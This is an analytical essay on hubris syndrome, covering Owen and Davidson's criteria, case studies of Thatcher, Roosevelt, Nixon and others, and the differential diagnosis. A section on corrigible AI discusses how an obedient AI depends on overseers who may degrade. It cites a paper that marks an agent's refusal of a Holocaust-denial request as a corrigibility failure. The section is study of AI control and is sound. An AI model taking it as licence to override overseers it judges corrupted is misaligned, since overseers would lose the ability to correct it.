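# Hubris syndrome: whether long-held power changes a leader's personality, and what that predicts for those who control advanced AI

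## What hubris syndrome is and why it bears on the control of AI

Hubris syndrome is a proposed psychiatric condition that appears in some people after they gain great power. A leader who was fit for office at the start grows contemptuous of advice, becomes convinced of a personal mission and begins to act recklessly. The central claim is that power can change a personality, which goes further than the familiar idea that power reveals character or lets people who were always arrogant act as they like.

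The British politician David Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson described hubris syndrome in a 2009 paper in the neurology journal *Brain*, which studied a century of American presidents and British prime ministers. They called it "a disorder of the possession of power" (quoted in Jarrett, 2009). In their account, the danger is greatest when a leader has had overwhelming success in power, has held it for years, and faces very little constraint. Constraint means anything that can stop or remove a leader, such as elections, courts, boards or colleagues.

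Owen and Davidson listed fourteen symptoms, among them a preoccupation with image and a belief that history or God will vindicate the leader. The new behaviour begins at some point during a leader's time in office, and Owen and Davidson expect it to fade once the leader no longer holds power. Margaret Thatcher is one of their cases. They judged that she developed the syndrome only in 1988, nine years after she became prime minister, according to the psychiatry podcast episode *Environmentally Induced Narcissism* (Aiken and Newsome, 2025).

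Someone who had behaved this way since the age of twenty would not have hubris syndrome, however bad the behaviour, and neither would someone with a mild version of it. Such people have hubristic traits, which can be useful. Owen (2010), in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, told New York psychiatrists that Franklin Roosevelt had many such traits, and that some made him a vibrant leader, but that in his judgement Roosevelt never had the syndrome.

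The rival explanation is selection, meaning that power goes to people who were already hubristic and office gives them room to show it. The two explanations call for different precautions. If selection fully explains the hubris, better vetting by those who choose leaders would help a good deal. But vetting cannot detect a change that begins only after years in office. Owen made this point in New York, saying that the leaders who worry him are often well qualified when they take up their posts and have given the people who chose them no warning.

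### Where the idea came from

Owen was a doctor before he became a politician, and he researched neuroscience at St Thomas's Hospital in London. In *Interview with the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (Bushnell, 2014), he said that for two years after his election to Parliament he kept working in the laboratory in the mornings and went to the House of Commons in the afternoons. He was Foreign Secretary from 1977 to 1979. Davidson was a professor of psychiatry at Duke University and directed a programme there on anxiety and traumatic stress.

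The idea is mostly Owen's. From 2002 he lectured and wrote on serious illness in heads of government, including how illness affected Anthony Eden's decisions in the Suez crisis of 1956. He said in The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators* that while working on a book about such cases, he noticed that some leaders were not exactly ill but had changed markedly in personality. According to the *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome* on Lord Owen's website, he then published an article in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* in 2006, a short book on hubris syndrome in 2007, a much longer book on illness in heads of government in 2008, and the paper with Davidson in 2009.

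The subtitle of Owen's 2007 book includes "the Intoxication of Power", a phrase he took from Bertrand Russell and often uses to sum up the syndrome. Russell used it in *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), in a chapter on the American philosopher John Dewey, where he objected to Dewey's wish to replace truth with "inquiry". Russell held that truth depends on facts largely outside human control, and that accepting this has helped to keep people humble. Without that check on pride, he thought, people move towards "a certain kind of madness", which he called the intoxication of power. He was writing about whole societies impressed by their own technology, and he noted that Dewey's philosophy celebrated the power of the community, unlike Nietzsche's, which celebrated the power of the individual. Owen applied the phrase to single leaders. Russell's reasoning still applies fairly well to them,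 since their pride also grows when nothing outside them resists it, although for Owen and Davidson that resistance comes mainly from other people rather than from facts.

Owen also had reasons for the words "hubris" and "syndrome". Half of his fourteen symptoms overlap with narcissistic personality disorder, an already recognised disorder of grandiosity, need for admiration and lack of empathy. But he told the New York audience that leaders would hate to be called narcissists and would find "hubris" less insulting. He also doubted that hubris syndrome would ever get the attention it deserved if people came to see it as part of narcissistic personality disorder. He explained that a syndrome is a collection of symptoms that occur together more often than apart. As a "lapsed neurologist", he did not think it his place to declare a new disorder, so the title of the 2009 paper is a question: "Hubris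 syndrome: an acquired personality disorder?"

Owen (2025), in *Zoom Presentation by David Owen to the 15th International Sakharov Conference*, said that hubris is not a medical term and that he now prefers the word "trait" to "disorder". He has become less cautious about the cause, however, and said in the same talk that the causal link between holding power and aberrant behaviour "is proven". That claim is too strong, because the 2009 paper is based on a reading of leaders' biographies, which can suggest a cause but cannot prove one. Even Selten (2023), who argues for official recognition in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, wrote only that, on substantial evidence, the syndrome "may develop" after someone has held great power for a considerable time.

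Owen founded a charity, the Daedalus Trust, to pay for research on the question. He announced it in the New York speech of October 2010, though his website dates it to 2011. It was named after the craftsman of Greek myth who warned his son Icarus not to fly too near the sun. In 2017 the trust merged with the Maudsley Philosophy Group, a London body made up mostly of psychiatrists. Outside medicine, business school researchers had begun to study hubris in chief executives before Owen published anything on the subject. In December 2025 Cambridge University Press published *Hubris, Ancient and Modern*, in which classicists, psychologists and management scholars compare their versions of the idea. In its opening chapter, *Introduction*, Cairns, Bouras and colleagues (2025) describe hubris as a term of art in the academic study of leadership.

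### Greek hybris and modern hubris

The Cambridge volume uses *hybris* for the Greek concept and *hubris* for the modern one, because the two differ more than the shared word suggests. *Hubris, ancient and modern* (2026), a review of the volume in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, credits a 1992 study by the classicist Nick Fisher with refuting the common view that hybris was pride punished by the gods. According to the review, scholars now generally agree that hybris belonged to the Greek understanding of honour, but they still dispute how far it lay in a person's settled disposition and how far in the effect on the victim. Greeks usually suspected the rich and powerful of hybris, but members of the elite also accused their social inferiors of it, for failing to stay in their place. Modern hubris is always shown by the powerful towards those below them. Hybris was never a good thing, while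 some modern researchers find a "bright side" to hubris, and Owen himself associates it with energy and a willingness to take risks. The closest ancient parallel to the syndrome is probably a sequence that Aristotle described and Douglas Cairns discusses in the volume, in which people who owe their success to luck credit their own ability, come to think themselves invulnerable, lose both fear and pity, and end by holding others in contempt.

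### An unusual kind of personality disorder

A personality disorder is a lasting, harmful pattern of thinking and behaving that normally begins by early adulthood. *6D10 Personality disorder* (2026), the current international definition in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases (ICD-11), describes problems with a person's sense of self or relationships that have lasted for an extended period (for example, two years or more) and appear across a range of personal and social situations.

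Hubris syndrome fits the description of a personality disorder badly. It can meet the two-year duration, since a prime minister can easily be hubristic for longer than that, but its onset is unusually late. Thatcher was in her sixties in 1988, and a clinician who finds a personality disorder in a woman of that age expects to trace it back through her whole adult life. Personality disorders also persist from one situation to the next, whereas Owen and Davidson expect hubris syndrome to fade when the leader loses power.

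Owen said in 2010 that he and Davidson had wondered whether the syndrome belonged among the personality disorders at all, or whether it was closer to the conditions that a stressful experience brings on and that disappear when the person's surroundings change. Selten would instead call it a "non-organic personality change", meaning a change of personality that follows great power or overwhelming success, without any injury or disease of the brain. He concedes that no such category exists. Aiken and Newsome see a precedent in the ICD, which has described personality changes after trauma, chronic pain and chronic psychiatric illness. Those descriptions come from ICD-10, which ICD-11 replaced in 2022, and the precedent is partial at best, because all three changes follow suffering, while hubris syndrome would follow power or success.

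As of 2026, neither of the two main classifications of mental disorders, ICD-11 and the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), lists hubris syndrome. ICD-11 has dropped most of the named personality disorders, so it has no obvious place for the syndrome. Clinicians using it first decide whether a personality disorder is present, and then which broad groups of traits describe it. Selten thinks two of those groups would cover a hubristic leader: disregard for the rights and feelings of others, and a tendency to act rashly.

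Because hubris syndrome is not listed in the diagnostic manuals, nobody who judges a leader can rely on an agreed diagnosis. The change may still occur, and it could do just as much harm as a listed condition. An institution that gives someone great power mostly needs to know whether that person will be different in ten years.

### Corrigible AI and the people who correct it

The people who control advanced AI may soon hold power of this sort. Many researchers fear that very capable AI systems will resist human control. One proposed answer is corrigible AI, which is built to let designated people, its overseers, correct, retrain or shut it down, and to help them do so. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an especially pure version, in which the AI's only goal is to keep its overseers ("principals" in the paper) able to guide and correct it. Such an AI would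 accept shutdown or a change of goals without resistance or deception, explain its reasoning, point out its own possible flaws, and ask for advice before taking an irreversible step. The approach is attractive because designers need not write a complete and correct account of human values into the AI beforehand, since the overseers supply the values as the work goes along.

Potham and Harms give the example of an overseer who tells an AI to maximise a company's profits. The AI first asks over what period, with what limits on its methods, and whether it should flag harm to outsiders. It also makes sure the overseer can change or stop the task at any time. This is sensible, and how well it turns out depends on the overseer's answers.

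Suppose the AI accepts corrections only from the company's founder. The founder then has sole correction authority, a position that either one person or a small group can hold. The directors and engineers can object, but the AI will not change course for them. In the first year, the founder tells it to stay well within the law and to report any harm it foresees. In the tenth year, after a long run of success, the founder tells it to use whatever methods work and to stop sending reports. A perfectly corrigible AI complies both times, and an engineer who inspected it in the tenth year would find it working as designed.

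Potham and Harms accept this. Among the examples they wrote to teach a model what corrigibility means is an overseer who orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. The agent refuses and offers accurate history instead, and they mark its response as a failure because it is pursuing something other than the overseer's power to correct it. To protect against bad overseers, they call for technical limits that hold whatever the overseer commands, for audits, and for certification of each overseer's competence and ethical grounding. But unless overseers are reassessed after they are certified, certification would miss the kind of change that Owen and Davidson describe.

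If an AI is only as good as the person it obeys, it matters a great deal how likely that person is to change for the worse after years of success and power in which hardly anyone could say no to them.

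## Applying the criteria to a leader's record

To estimate how likely such a change is, researchers must first decide which leaders have changed. In the 2009 *Brain* paper, Owen and Davidson listed fourteen symptoms and specified how many a leader must show. They compared each symptom with the personality disorders in DSM-IV, the American psychiatric manual then in use. Seven matched narcissistic personality disorder, one matched antisocial personality disorder (a lasting disregard for other people's rights), and one matched histrionic personality disorder (excessive emotion and attention-seeking). They called the other five unique, meaning not classified elsewhere.

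| | Symptom, in plain words | Nearest disorder in DSM-IV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees the world mainly as a place to use power and win glory | Narcissistic |
| 2 | Tends to choose actions that will make them look good | Narcissistic |
| 3 | Cares far too much about image and presentation | Narcissistic |
| 4 | Talks about current work in a messianic, exalted way | Narcissistic |
| 5 | Treats the interests and outlook of the nation or organisation as identical with their own | Unique |
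| 6 | Speaks of themselves in the third person or as the royal "we" | Unique |
| 7 | Trusts their own judgement too much and despises advice or criticism | Narcissistic |
| 8 | Believes they personally can achieve almost anything | Narcissistic |
| 9 | Feels answerable to history or God rather than to colleagues or the public | Narcissistic |
| 10 | Has an unshakable belief that history or God will vindicate them | Unique |
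| 11 | Loses contact with reality, often while growing more isolated | Antisocial |
| 12 | Is restless, reckless and impulsive | Unique |
| 13 | Is so sure a course is morally right that they stop weighing practicality, cost or results | Unique |
| 14 | Makes a mess of things because overconfidence led them to neglect the details of policy | Histrionic |

Under this proposal, a leader has the syndrome if they show at least three of the fourteen symptoms, including at least one unique to it. Owen gave Bushnell the same rule five years later. Owen's main example of the last symptom was George W. Bush and Tony Blair's failure to plan for the aftermath of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

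In the 2009 paper, the tenth symptom is an unshakable belief that the leader will be vindicated in the court of history or God. Selten shortens this to an "unshakable belief to be vindicated in court", which sounds like confidence about a lawsuit.

Some of the symptoms match DSM-IV criteria only loosely. Owen and Davidson pair loss of contact with reality with two antisocial criteria: impulsiveness or failure to plan ahead, and reckless disregard for safety. Those criteria fit the symptom of restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness much better, yet Owen and Davidson class that symptom as unique to hubris syndrome. They pair incompetence with a histrionic criterion that describes a vague and impressionistic way of speaking. The seven narcissistic symptoms cover only five of the nine DSM-IV criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, and the four left out include the need for admiration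 and the lack of empathy.

In *The Hubris Syndrome*, the historian Robert Skidelsky (2007) considered a leader's belief that they are indispensable to be the chief symptom, and he was surprised that Owen's list left it out. The 2009 list leaves it out too.

### How much the rule lets through

There are 364 ways to choose three symptoms from fourteen. Of these, 84 use only the nine symptoms that are not unique, so they fail, and the other 280 qualify:

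C(14,3) − C(9,3) = 364 − 84 = 280

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Most of the qualifying profiles (180) contain just one unique symptom. Leaders may show more than three symptoms, and including those combinations raises the qualifying total to 15,812.

Two leaders can therefore both have the syndrome without sharing a symptom. One might seek glory, worry too much about his image and speak of himself in the third person, while another might despise advice, lose contact with reality and act recklessly. Up to four leaders could qualify without any two sharing a symptom. This cannot happen with narcissistic personality disorder, because DSM-IV requires five of nine criteria, and any two sets of five must share at least one.

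The looseness would do little harm if the fourteen symptoms tended to occur together, as the symptoms of a syndrome should. Researchers could check this by scoring many leaders on every symptom and seeing which symptoms cluster, but Owen and Davidson did not.

The symptoms also overlap, so having three of them is less significant than it sounds. A leader who is certain that God will vindicate them presumably already feels answerable to God, so anyone with the tenth symptom nearly always has the ninth. If that leader also shows contempt for advice, they reach the threshold on what is more or less one attitude. Selten observes that twelve of the fourteen symptoms refer to grandiosity, and that some are "rather complex blends". For example, it is unclear whether a leader who is restless but never reckless shows the twelfth symptom. The criteria also set no minimum severity, so a rater could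 count three faint symptoms the same as three glaring ones.

### From a biography to a judgement

Counting symptoms is the last part of the job. Because Owen and Davidson define the syndrome as a change that follows power, a rater has to work through a leader's life roughly in this order:

1. Establish the leader's earlier personality from letters, memoirs, colleagues' accounts and past decisions.
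2. Date the gain of power.
3. Date the first symptoms.
4. Check whether the symptoms grew worse or more numerous.
5. Count the symptoms and apply the rule.

The inquiry can end at the first step if the leader's hubris is lifelong, because that does not count as the syndrome. Owen also told Bushnell that the syndrome occurs only in people who have no mental illness and whose personalities could have passed for normal.

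### Margaret Thatcher

Owen and Davidson judge that Thatcher had hubris syndrome, but only from 1988. Her record contains plenty of behaviour that could count towards the criteria, but the 1988 start date is much harder to support.

Thatcher entered Parliament in 1959, ran the education department from 1970 to 1974 and won the Conservative leadership in 1975. She was combative throughout, but she also planned carefully and could tell when she was beaten. In February 1981, as prime minister, she gave way to the miners over pit closures because Britain had too little coal in stock to sit out a strike. Her government then built up the stocks, and when a strike came in 1984 she fought it for a year and won. Her handling of the dispute shows no clear sign of lost contact with reality or neglect of practical detail.

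Owen and Davidson count their nine years from May 1979, when she became prime minister. But victory in the Falklands War in 1982 and a landslide election in 1983 gave her far more authority over her party than she had at the start, so one could also say that the change came roughly five years after she became dominant.

The best evidence for an onset in 1988 comes from the two years that followed. William Whitelaw, the deputy who used to restrain Thatcher, had just left the government because of illness. In March 1989 she used the royal "we" to announce that she had become a grandmother. That July she removed Geoffrey Howe from the Foreign Office, after he and her chancellor, Nigel Lawson, had pressed her to commit Britain to joining the European exchange rate mechanism. Lawson resigned in October, when she refused to dismiss a personal economic adviser who kept contradicting him. In April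 1990 she introduced the poll tax in England and Wales, a flat charge on nearly every adult to pay for local services, one day after a large riot against it in London. Howe resigned in November, and she lost office later that month.

A rater who reads these events as Owen and Davidson would can fairly easily find three symptoms: the royal "we", contempt for advice, and a conviction about the poll tax so strong that she stopped weighing its cost. Two of these are unique to the syndrome, so she meets the criteria. Her record also shows some progression, from the demotion of one senior minister to the resignation of two and then a revolt. But the same could well have happened to any government in its eleventh year, with high interest rates and terrible polls, under a prime minister whose personality had not changed.

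There is another problem with the dates. Thatcher's government published its plan for the poll tax in January 1986, though Lawson had warned against it in 1985. Michael Heseltine walked out of her Cabinet that month, complaining about how she ran it. In 1981 she kept to a severe budget against the public advice of hundreds of economists, then dismissed several ministers who disagreed with her. A hostile rater could find both contempt for advice and a moral certainty that overrode cost in her conduct in 1981, and would then need only one more symptom for the diagnosis.

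So a rater has to apply the rule at least twice. To support the judgement that Thatcher changed in 1988, the rater must show that she met the rule in 1989 and that she did not meet it in, say, 1985, using the same kind of evidence and the same strictness. This is difficult because by the end of her premiership she had demoted or driven out more of the people describing her.

### Franklin Roosevelt

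Roosevelt was president from 1933 until he died in 1945, a little longer than Thatcher was prime minister. Owen and Davidson judge that he had hubristic traits but never developed the syndrome, though it is hard to see why on a plain reading of the rule.

In November 1936 Franklin Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states. Three months later he asked Congress for the power to add up to six justices to the Supreme Court, which had struck down several of his main laws. He had consulted hardly any of the congressional leaders whose support he needed. The Senate, where his own party had an enormous majority, rejected the plan in July 1937. In 1938 he campaigned against conservative Democrats in their primaries, and most of them won anyway.

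A rater inclined to find symptoms could find three: excessive confidence with contempt for advice, a habit of treating the nation's interests as his own, and a broad vision that overrode practicality. The last two are unique to the syndrome. All three follow an overwhelming success, and they are much the same as Thatcher's symptoms.

The most likely defence of Owen and Davidson's verdict is that these episodes were fairly brief and that Roosevelt learned from them. He also had a good deal of humour and some cynicism, and Jarrett quotes the two men as saying that both help protect a leader from disproportionate hubris. These are reasonable grounds for judging a person, but neither humour nor the ability to recover from a mistake is part of the rule. The line between traits and syndrome therefore depends on an overall impression of severity that Owen and Davidson did not define, so another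 rater could apply their checklist faithfully and disagree with them.

The symptom that Skidelsky thinks is missing from the criteria would make it harder to clear Roosevelt of hubris syndrome. He was the first president to serve more than two terms, and in 1944 he ran for a fourth while gravely ill. The war gave him a defensible reason to run both times, but leaders who think they are indispensable can usually find such a reason.

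### Whether independent raters would agree

Nobody appears to have shown that raters who do not know how a leader's career ended would agree about who has the syndrome. Selten, who wants the syndrome recognised, treats agreement between raters as an unsolved problem and accepts that a syndrome deserves no scientific status if experts cannot agree on who has it. Psychiatrists normally test agreement by having several observers attend the same interview. Leaders with hubris syndrome are very unlikely to sit for one, and Selten thinks this may be one reason why the profession has avoided the subject.

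The Thatcher case cannot fill the gap. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of his 2006 article, Owen chose three living leaders, Thatcher, Blair and Bush, as examples of hubris. The fourteen criteria appeared in *Brain* three years later, so it is no surprise that they fit her. Owen had also led a rival party in the House of Commons during much of her time in office, so he saw her up close but was hardly neutral.

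Knowing the outcome can distort the symptom count as well. In April 1982 Thatcher sent a naval force some 8,000 miles to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. People remember this considerable gamble as resolve because it succeeded, but if the ships had been sunk, it would probably be the main evidence of her recklessness. The fourteenth symptom makes the problem worse, since it applies only where things have gone wrong. A rater assessing a leader still in office cannot use it until the results of a policy are known.

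In a fair test, researchers would take minutes, letters and transcripts from several leaders and remove names, dates and mentions of later events. They would mix material from before and after the supposed onset with material from leaders whom Owen and Davidson judged not to have the syndrome. Raters would then score each bundle separately, and the researchers would allow for chance agreement. If two raters each call a quarter of the bundles hubristic, they will agree on 62.5% of them by chance (6.25% where both say yes and 56.25% where both say no). Anyone qualified to do the rating would probably recognise Thatcher quickly, so obscure ministers and company directors might make better material.

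Other researchers have at least applied the idea beyond Owen's own examples. *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* (Magyari, Pléh and Forgács, 2022) set out to identify affected Hungarian prime ministers from markers in their spontaneous speech. That method does not show whether two people reading the same biography would count the same symptoms.

Selten suggests two studies. In one, researchers would recruit very successful young politicians and business people and follow them over time. In the other, a group of experts would follow heads of government who have already been in office for more than eight or ten years. The first would be much better for detecting a change, because researchers would record each person's earlier personality before anyone knew what became of them. But it would be slow and expensive, since few of the recruits would ever gain great power. The second could show whether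 experts agree, but it starts too late to establish a baseline. Experts who began observing Thatcher after eight years in office would have had about a year to do so before the onset that Owen and Davidson propose.

### Selten's revised criteria

Selten thinks Owen and Davidson's description very good, but he replaces their checklist with seven conditions, all of which a leader must meet:

- The leader's personality has changed from its earlier pattern, and the change has lasted at least three months.
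- The disturbance meets the criteria for a personality disorder, apart from the usual onset by early adulthood.
- It developed after the person gained considerable power or achieved overwhelming success.
- Harmful traits have newly appeared or markedly increased, both in how the person regards others and in how rashly they act.
- Grandiosity is among them. Selten describes this as a belief in one's own superiority, with self-centredness, a sense of entitlement and condescension.
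- So is at least one of impulsivity, irresponsibility, recklessness and lack of planning.
- No other disorder or health condition explains the disturbance.

He requires rashness because he thinks arrogant people do little harm unless they are also disinhibited. He leaves out distractibility, another common sign of disinhibition, because he says it does little damage to others, which is debatable when the person runs a country.

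This test is stricter because all fifteen possible combinations of the four rash traits must come with grandiosity, so any two leaders with the diagnosis share at least that important trait. The test also now formally requires a change in personality, so a rater can no longer make the diagnosis from symptoms in office without assessing what the leader was like before.

Selten's criteria are broader in other respects. His third condition includes people who have had great success without holding power, which would fit some of the artists and gurus whom Aiken and Newsome include. He also allows the diagnosis in someone who already has an ordinary personality disorder, whereas Owen limits it to people who were normal before. Selten's approach is realistic about who rises to the top, but it requires the rater to distinguish a marked increase in grandiosity from grandiosity that was already there.

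The minimum durations in the two conditions are hard to reconcile. The first condition requires three months. The second waives only the age of onset for a personality disorder, so ICD-11's guideline of roughly two years or more would still apply. A leader who has been grandiose and reckless for six months would meet the first condition and probably fail the second. Selten would need to specify which duration he means.

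Under these conditions, Thatcher's use of the royal "we" no longer counts in itself, and neither would a belief that history would vindicate her. She belittled Howe in front of colleagues, which is decent evidence of condescension. If this was markedly worse than her behaviour in the early 1980s, it would also help establish grandiosity. It is still as hard to date the change in her behaviour.

The second condition is also in doubt, because a personality disorder is not confined to one setting. Thatcher was overbearing with her Cabinet, but many of the secretaries and junior officials who worked for her remembered her as considerate, so she may not meet this condition.

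The rashness criterion is the hardest to satisfy. Thatcher worked late into the night on her papers, and even her critics would be unlikely to accuse her of failing to plan. For impulsivity, a rater might point to October 1990, when she departed from her prepared text in the House of Commons and rejected plans for closer European union with "No. No. No." Howe resigned two days later. But one outburst is weak evidence of a lasting trait, and she had held those views for years. The remaining evidence is the poll tax, which her government spent more than four years preparing and which she pushed through despite warnings from her own chancellor. A rater can keep Owen and Davidson's diagnosis only if they consider the tax reckless rather than a thoroughly prepared mistake.

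## Ruling out illness, lifelong personality and circumstance

A leader can meet the criteria for hubris syndrome for reasons that have little to do with power, so an assessor has to look for other explanations. It makes sense to start with illness, drugs and drink, which often leave medical records, and then to consider lifelong personality. Circumstance comes last, because it could explain the conduct of someone who is healthy and has not changed.

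### Illness, drugs and drink

Bipolar disorder is the illness that looks most like hubris syndrome. People with it have periods of depression and periods of mania or its milder form, hypomania. During mania or hypomania, they can be grandiose, restless, reckless and impatient with advice. Aiken and Newsome ask their listeners which of four conditions can mimic hubris syndrome, and hypomania is the only plausible answer. The main difference is timing. Manic episodes last from days to months, usually with very little sleep. They tend to start in the teens or twenties, whether or not the person has any power, and can come back after the person has lost it. Hubris syndrome should begin in office, last for years and fade after the leader leaves.

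Owen and Davidson judged that Theodore Roosevelt and Lyndon Johnson had bipolar disorder, so they attributed hubristic traits to both presidents but not the syndrome. Roosevelt is the easier case because his exaltation began before his presidency and continued after it. He was known for his frantic energy as a student, some twenty years before he became president. In 1912, more than three years after he left office, he told his supporters that they stood at Armageddon and battled for the Lord.

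Johnson had bouts of depression long before he was president, including a deep one after a heart attack in 1955. After a gallbladder operation in 1965, he was low enough to consider resigning. But his worst decisions, on Vietnam, came after his landslide victory in 1964, the order Owen and Davidson would expect in hubris syndrome. However, he announced in March 1968 that he would not run again, which leaders who think they are indispensable seldom do.

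Owen told his New York audience that he had excluded anyone with a history of depression because the manic phases of bipolar disorder are hard to detect from biographies. This is prudent for a researcher who wants a few unambiguous cases, but it works badly as a rule for assessing leaders, since past depression presumably doesn't protect anyone from the effects of power. Owen counted seven American presidents who had a mental illness while in office between 1906 and 2006. Eighteen men held the post in that period, so applying the exclusion strictly would rule out the syndrome in nearly two-fifths of them. Selten's rule is better because it excludes a leader only if the other disorder explains the disturbance.

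Amphetamines can make a person overconfident, irritable and rash within hours. An assessor would compare the dates of the doses with those of the behaviour. If the drug was responsible, the behaviour should ease within days or weeks of the last dose. Anthony Eden was taking Drinamyl, a mixture of an amphetamine and a barbiturate, when he sent British forces into Egypt in the Suez crisis of 1956. He had been prime minister for about eighteen months, and a failed operation had injured his bile duct and left him with recurrent high fevers. Owen and Davidson did not diagnose hubris syndrome in him, and the diagnosis would be hard to justify given his short time in power, his illness and the drug.

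John Kennedy handled two crises very differently while in the same job and with the same illnesses. In April 1961 he allowed about 1,500 opponents of Fidel Castro to make a disastrous landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba. Several doctors were treating him at the time with little coordination. One injected procaine for his back pain, while another gave him amphetamines and extra steroids. By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a recognised specialist, Hans Kraus, had insisted on full control of his treatment and reduced the harmful combination of drugs. Owen links Kennedy's much better judgement in 1962 to this improvement in his health. Whatever the reason, his decisions improved the longer he held power, which is the reverse of hubris syndrome. Owen and Davidson attributed only hubristic traits to him, not the syndrome.

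To rule out alcohol, the assessor would ask whether the behaviour came and went with the drinking. Owen and Davidson recorded alcohol abuse in Richard Nixon and again found only hubristic traits, not the full syndrome. The psychiatrist Gerald Russell disagreed. He thought there was strong evidence of the syndrome in Nixon, especially after the landslide of November 1972, and chose him as one of his two main examples. In Nixon's last months in office, his defence secretary was so worried about the president's mental state that he told the military chiefs to consult him before carrying out any order from Nixon.

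Nixon's recordings make his case unusually easy to check. On the tape that ended his presidency, he agreed to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation of the Watergate break-in. The conversation took place in the morning, so drink is an unlikely explanation. Hubris syndrome also seems unlikely, because this was June 1972, before his landslide re-election, and he sounds more worried than exalted. Nixon had been a suspicious loner for decades, and his lifelong personality probably explains the cover-up better than either.

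Brain disease usually shows in physical signs or in how it progresses. A stroke changes a person suddenly, often with paralysis or trouble speaking. Some dementias begin in middle age with rash behaviour and a loss of empathy, so they are easier to confuse with hubris, but they keep getting worse after the patient leaves office. Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919 that paralysed his left side. Afterwards he refused to compromise with the Senate over American membership of the League of Nations, and he hoped for a third term although he could barely work. The stroke could account for the change, and Owen and Davidson did not count him as a case. But Wilson had also been inflexible about ten years earlier, when, as president of Princeton University, he fought a dean and many of the trustees over a new graduate college and lost.

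Selten thinks that mania, hypomania and the effects of stimulants are not very hard to distinguish from hubris syndrome. This is probably true of a living leader whose doctors keep proper records, but less so of dead leaders, many of whom hid their illnesses.

### Lifelong narcissism

Selten considers narcissistic personality disorder the hardest condition to exclude. A lifelong narcissist and a leader with hubris syndrome might behave identically in their tenth year in office. Only their behaviour before they had power would distinguish them, so the diagnosis depends on the period with the weakest evidence.

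Selten expects most people who develop the syndrome to have functioned very well beforehand. He reasons that people who show exaggerated pride and contempt for others have difficulty winning elections or making a brilliant career. But ambitious narcissists have good reason to charm voters and patrons for as long as they need them. *Hubris, ancient and modern* summarises a chapter by the psychologists Ana Guinote and Kyoo Hwa Kim, who argue that people often gain power because of their dispositions, and that power then inflates their sense of superiority. If so, the same leader's hubris can come partly from existing personality and partly from holding power.

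Owen's account makes it harder to separate the acquired syndrome from lifelong personality. In *Psychiatry and politicians*, Owen (2011) wrote that the hardest people to guard against are apparently normal ones who acquire the syndrome, but that they often had hubristic traits long before they led anything. He also observed that such changes often emerge too slowly for the people closest to the leader to notice.

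Most of what we know about a leader's early life comes from accounts written after the leader became famous. Even a perfect record would be misleading, because several of the fourteen symptoms can hardly appear in someone without power. A junior lawyer cannot confuse her own interests with the nation's, and she has no policy details to neglect. Almost anyone would score low on the checklist at thirty and could score much higher as prime minister without any change in personality.

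The remedy is to rely on behaviour that is possible at any rank, such as how the person treated juniors, took criticism or gambled with their own money. Behaviour in smaller posts is also useful evidence. At Princeton, Wilson had authority over a few hundred people and answered to a board that could refuse him, and he behaved there much as he later did in Washington.

Owen and Davidson themselves noticed that narcissistic personality disorder is surprisingly unstable. Owen reported that only 46% to 50% of cases kept the diagnosis at follow-up, and that four of twenty patients in one study met the criteria only at follow-up. He and Davidson thought narcissism itself might therefore depend partly on a person's surroundings. The instability also weakens the evidence for hubris syndrome. If ten ordinary narcissists left high office and lost the diagnosis at the usual rate, about five would no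 longer qualify some years later, and an observer could mistake this for five remissions caused by the loss of power. A late onset could also be a coincidence. To rule out coincidence, researchers would have to show across many leaders that the changes follow gains and losses of power more closely than chance would predict.

### Circumstance

Even a leader with no illness or lifelong disorder may only seem to have changed. In *Mental states and political decisions*, the war historian Lawrence Freedman (2011) argues that people judge leaders' decisions by their outcomes, and that bad decisions often have simpler explanations than a disturbed mind.

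Freedman, who uses Kennedy as one of his examples, sees much continuity between the two Cuban crises. In both, Kennedy was anxious not to look weak and wanted to avoid escalation. In 1961 he inherited a well-advanced plan and did not question the CIA and the military closely enough about it. He was far more careful with their advice in 1962, partly because the plan had gone so badly. Freedman grants that Kennedy was in pain and on poor form when he met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, but he finds no evidence that illness led Kennedy to any wild decision. His account explains what happened without relying on drugs or recovery from them.

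Freedman also points out that even well-balanced people in high office are short of time and information, have conflicting aims and depend on inefficient organisations. So an assessor should compare a leader with other competent people in the same position, not with someone who weighs every option perfectly. For example, all three candidates in the final ballot to replace Thatcher in November 1990 had promised to review the poll tax, although they faced the same voters and public finances. This suggests that her situation alone does not explain why she persisted with the tax, but it does not show that she had changed.

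Traits of this kind are also not always harmful. Freedman notes that Thatcher took another large gamble when she decided she could do business with Mikhail Gorbachev, the incoming Soviet leader, and she was right. He thinks that egomaniacs are sometimes right when the sensible consensus is wrong, and that officials may prefer an arrogant but decisive leader to a very cautious one. He also doubts that anyone can say objectively when self-confidence becomes excessive or concern for image disproportionate.

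An assessor can avoid part of this objection by studying how a leader reached a decision, not its result. Records can show whether Kennedy questioned his advisers before the Bay of Pigs, and that evidence would be the same if the landing had succeeded. But deciding how much questioning is enough still takes judgement, and Freedman is right that a checklist does not remove the need for it.

According to *Hubris, ancient and modern*, the management scholar Dennis Tourish argues that researchers have paid too much attention to the pathologies of business leaders and too little to the ways companies encourage hubris. He identifies five dynamics that allow it to thrive in business and suggests how to curb them.

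If Tourish is right that an organisation produces the behaviour, replacing the leader should not end it. The oil company BP is a possible example. Owen thinks it very likely that a culture of hubris developed there under John Browne, its chief executive until 2007, and that Browne developed many features of the syndrome in his last few years. His successor, Tony Hayward, said he was "gobsmacked" by the lack of technical and safety rigour he found, and Owen sees good evidence that Hayward was trying to change the culture. Yet in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling for BP, and Owen suspects that collective hubris contributed. If he is right, the hubris persisted after Browne left, as Tourish would predict. But a leader can also shape a company so thoroughly that the effects persist after he leaves, so one case cannot settle whether the hubris began with the organisation or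 the leader.

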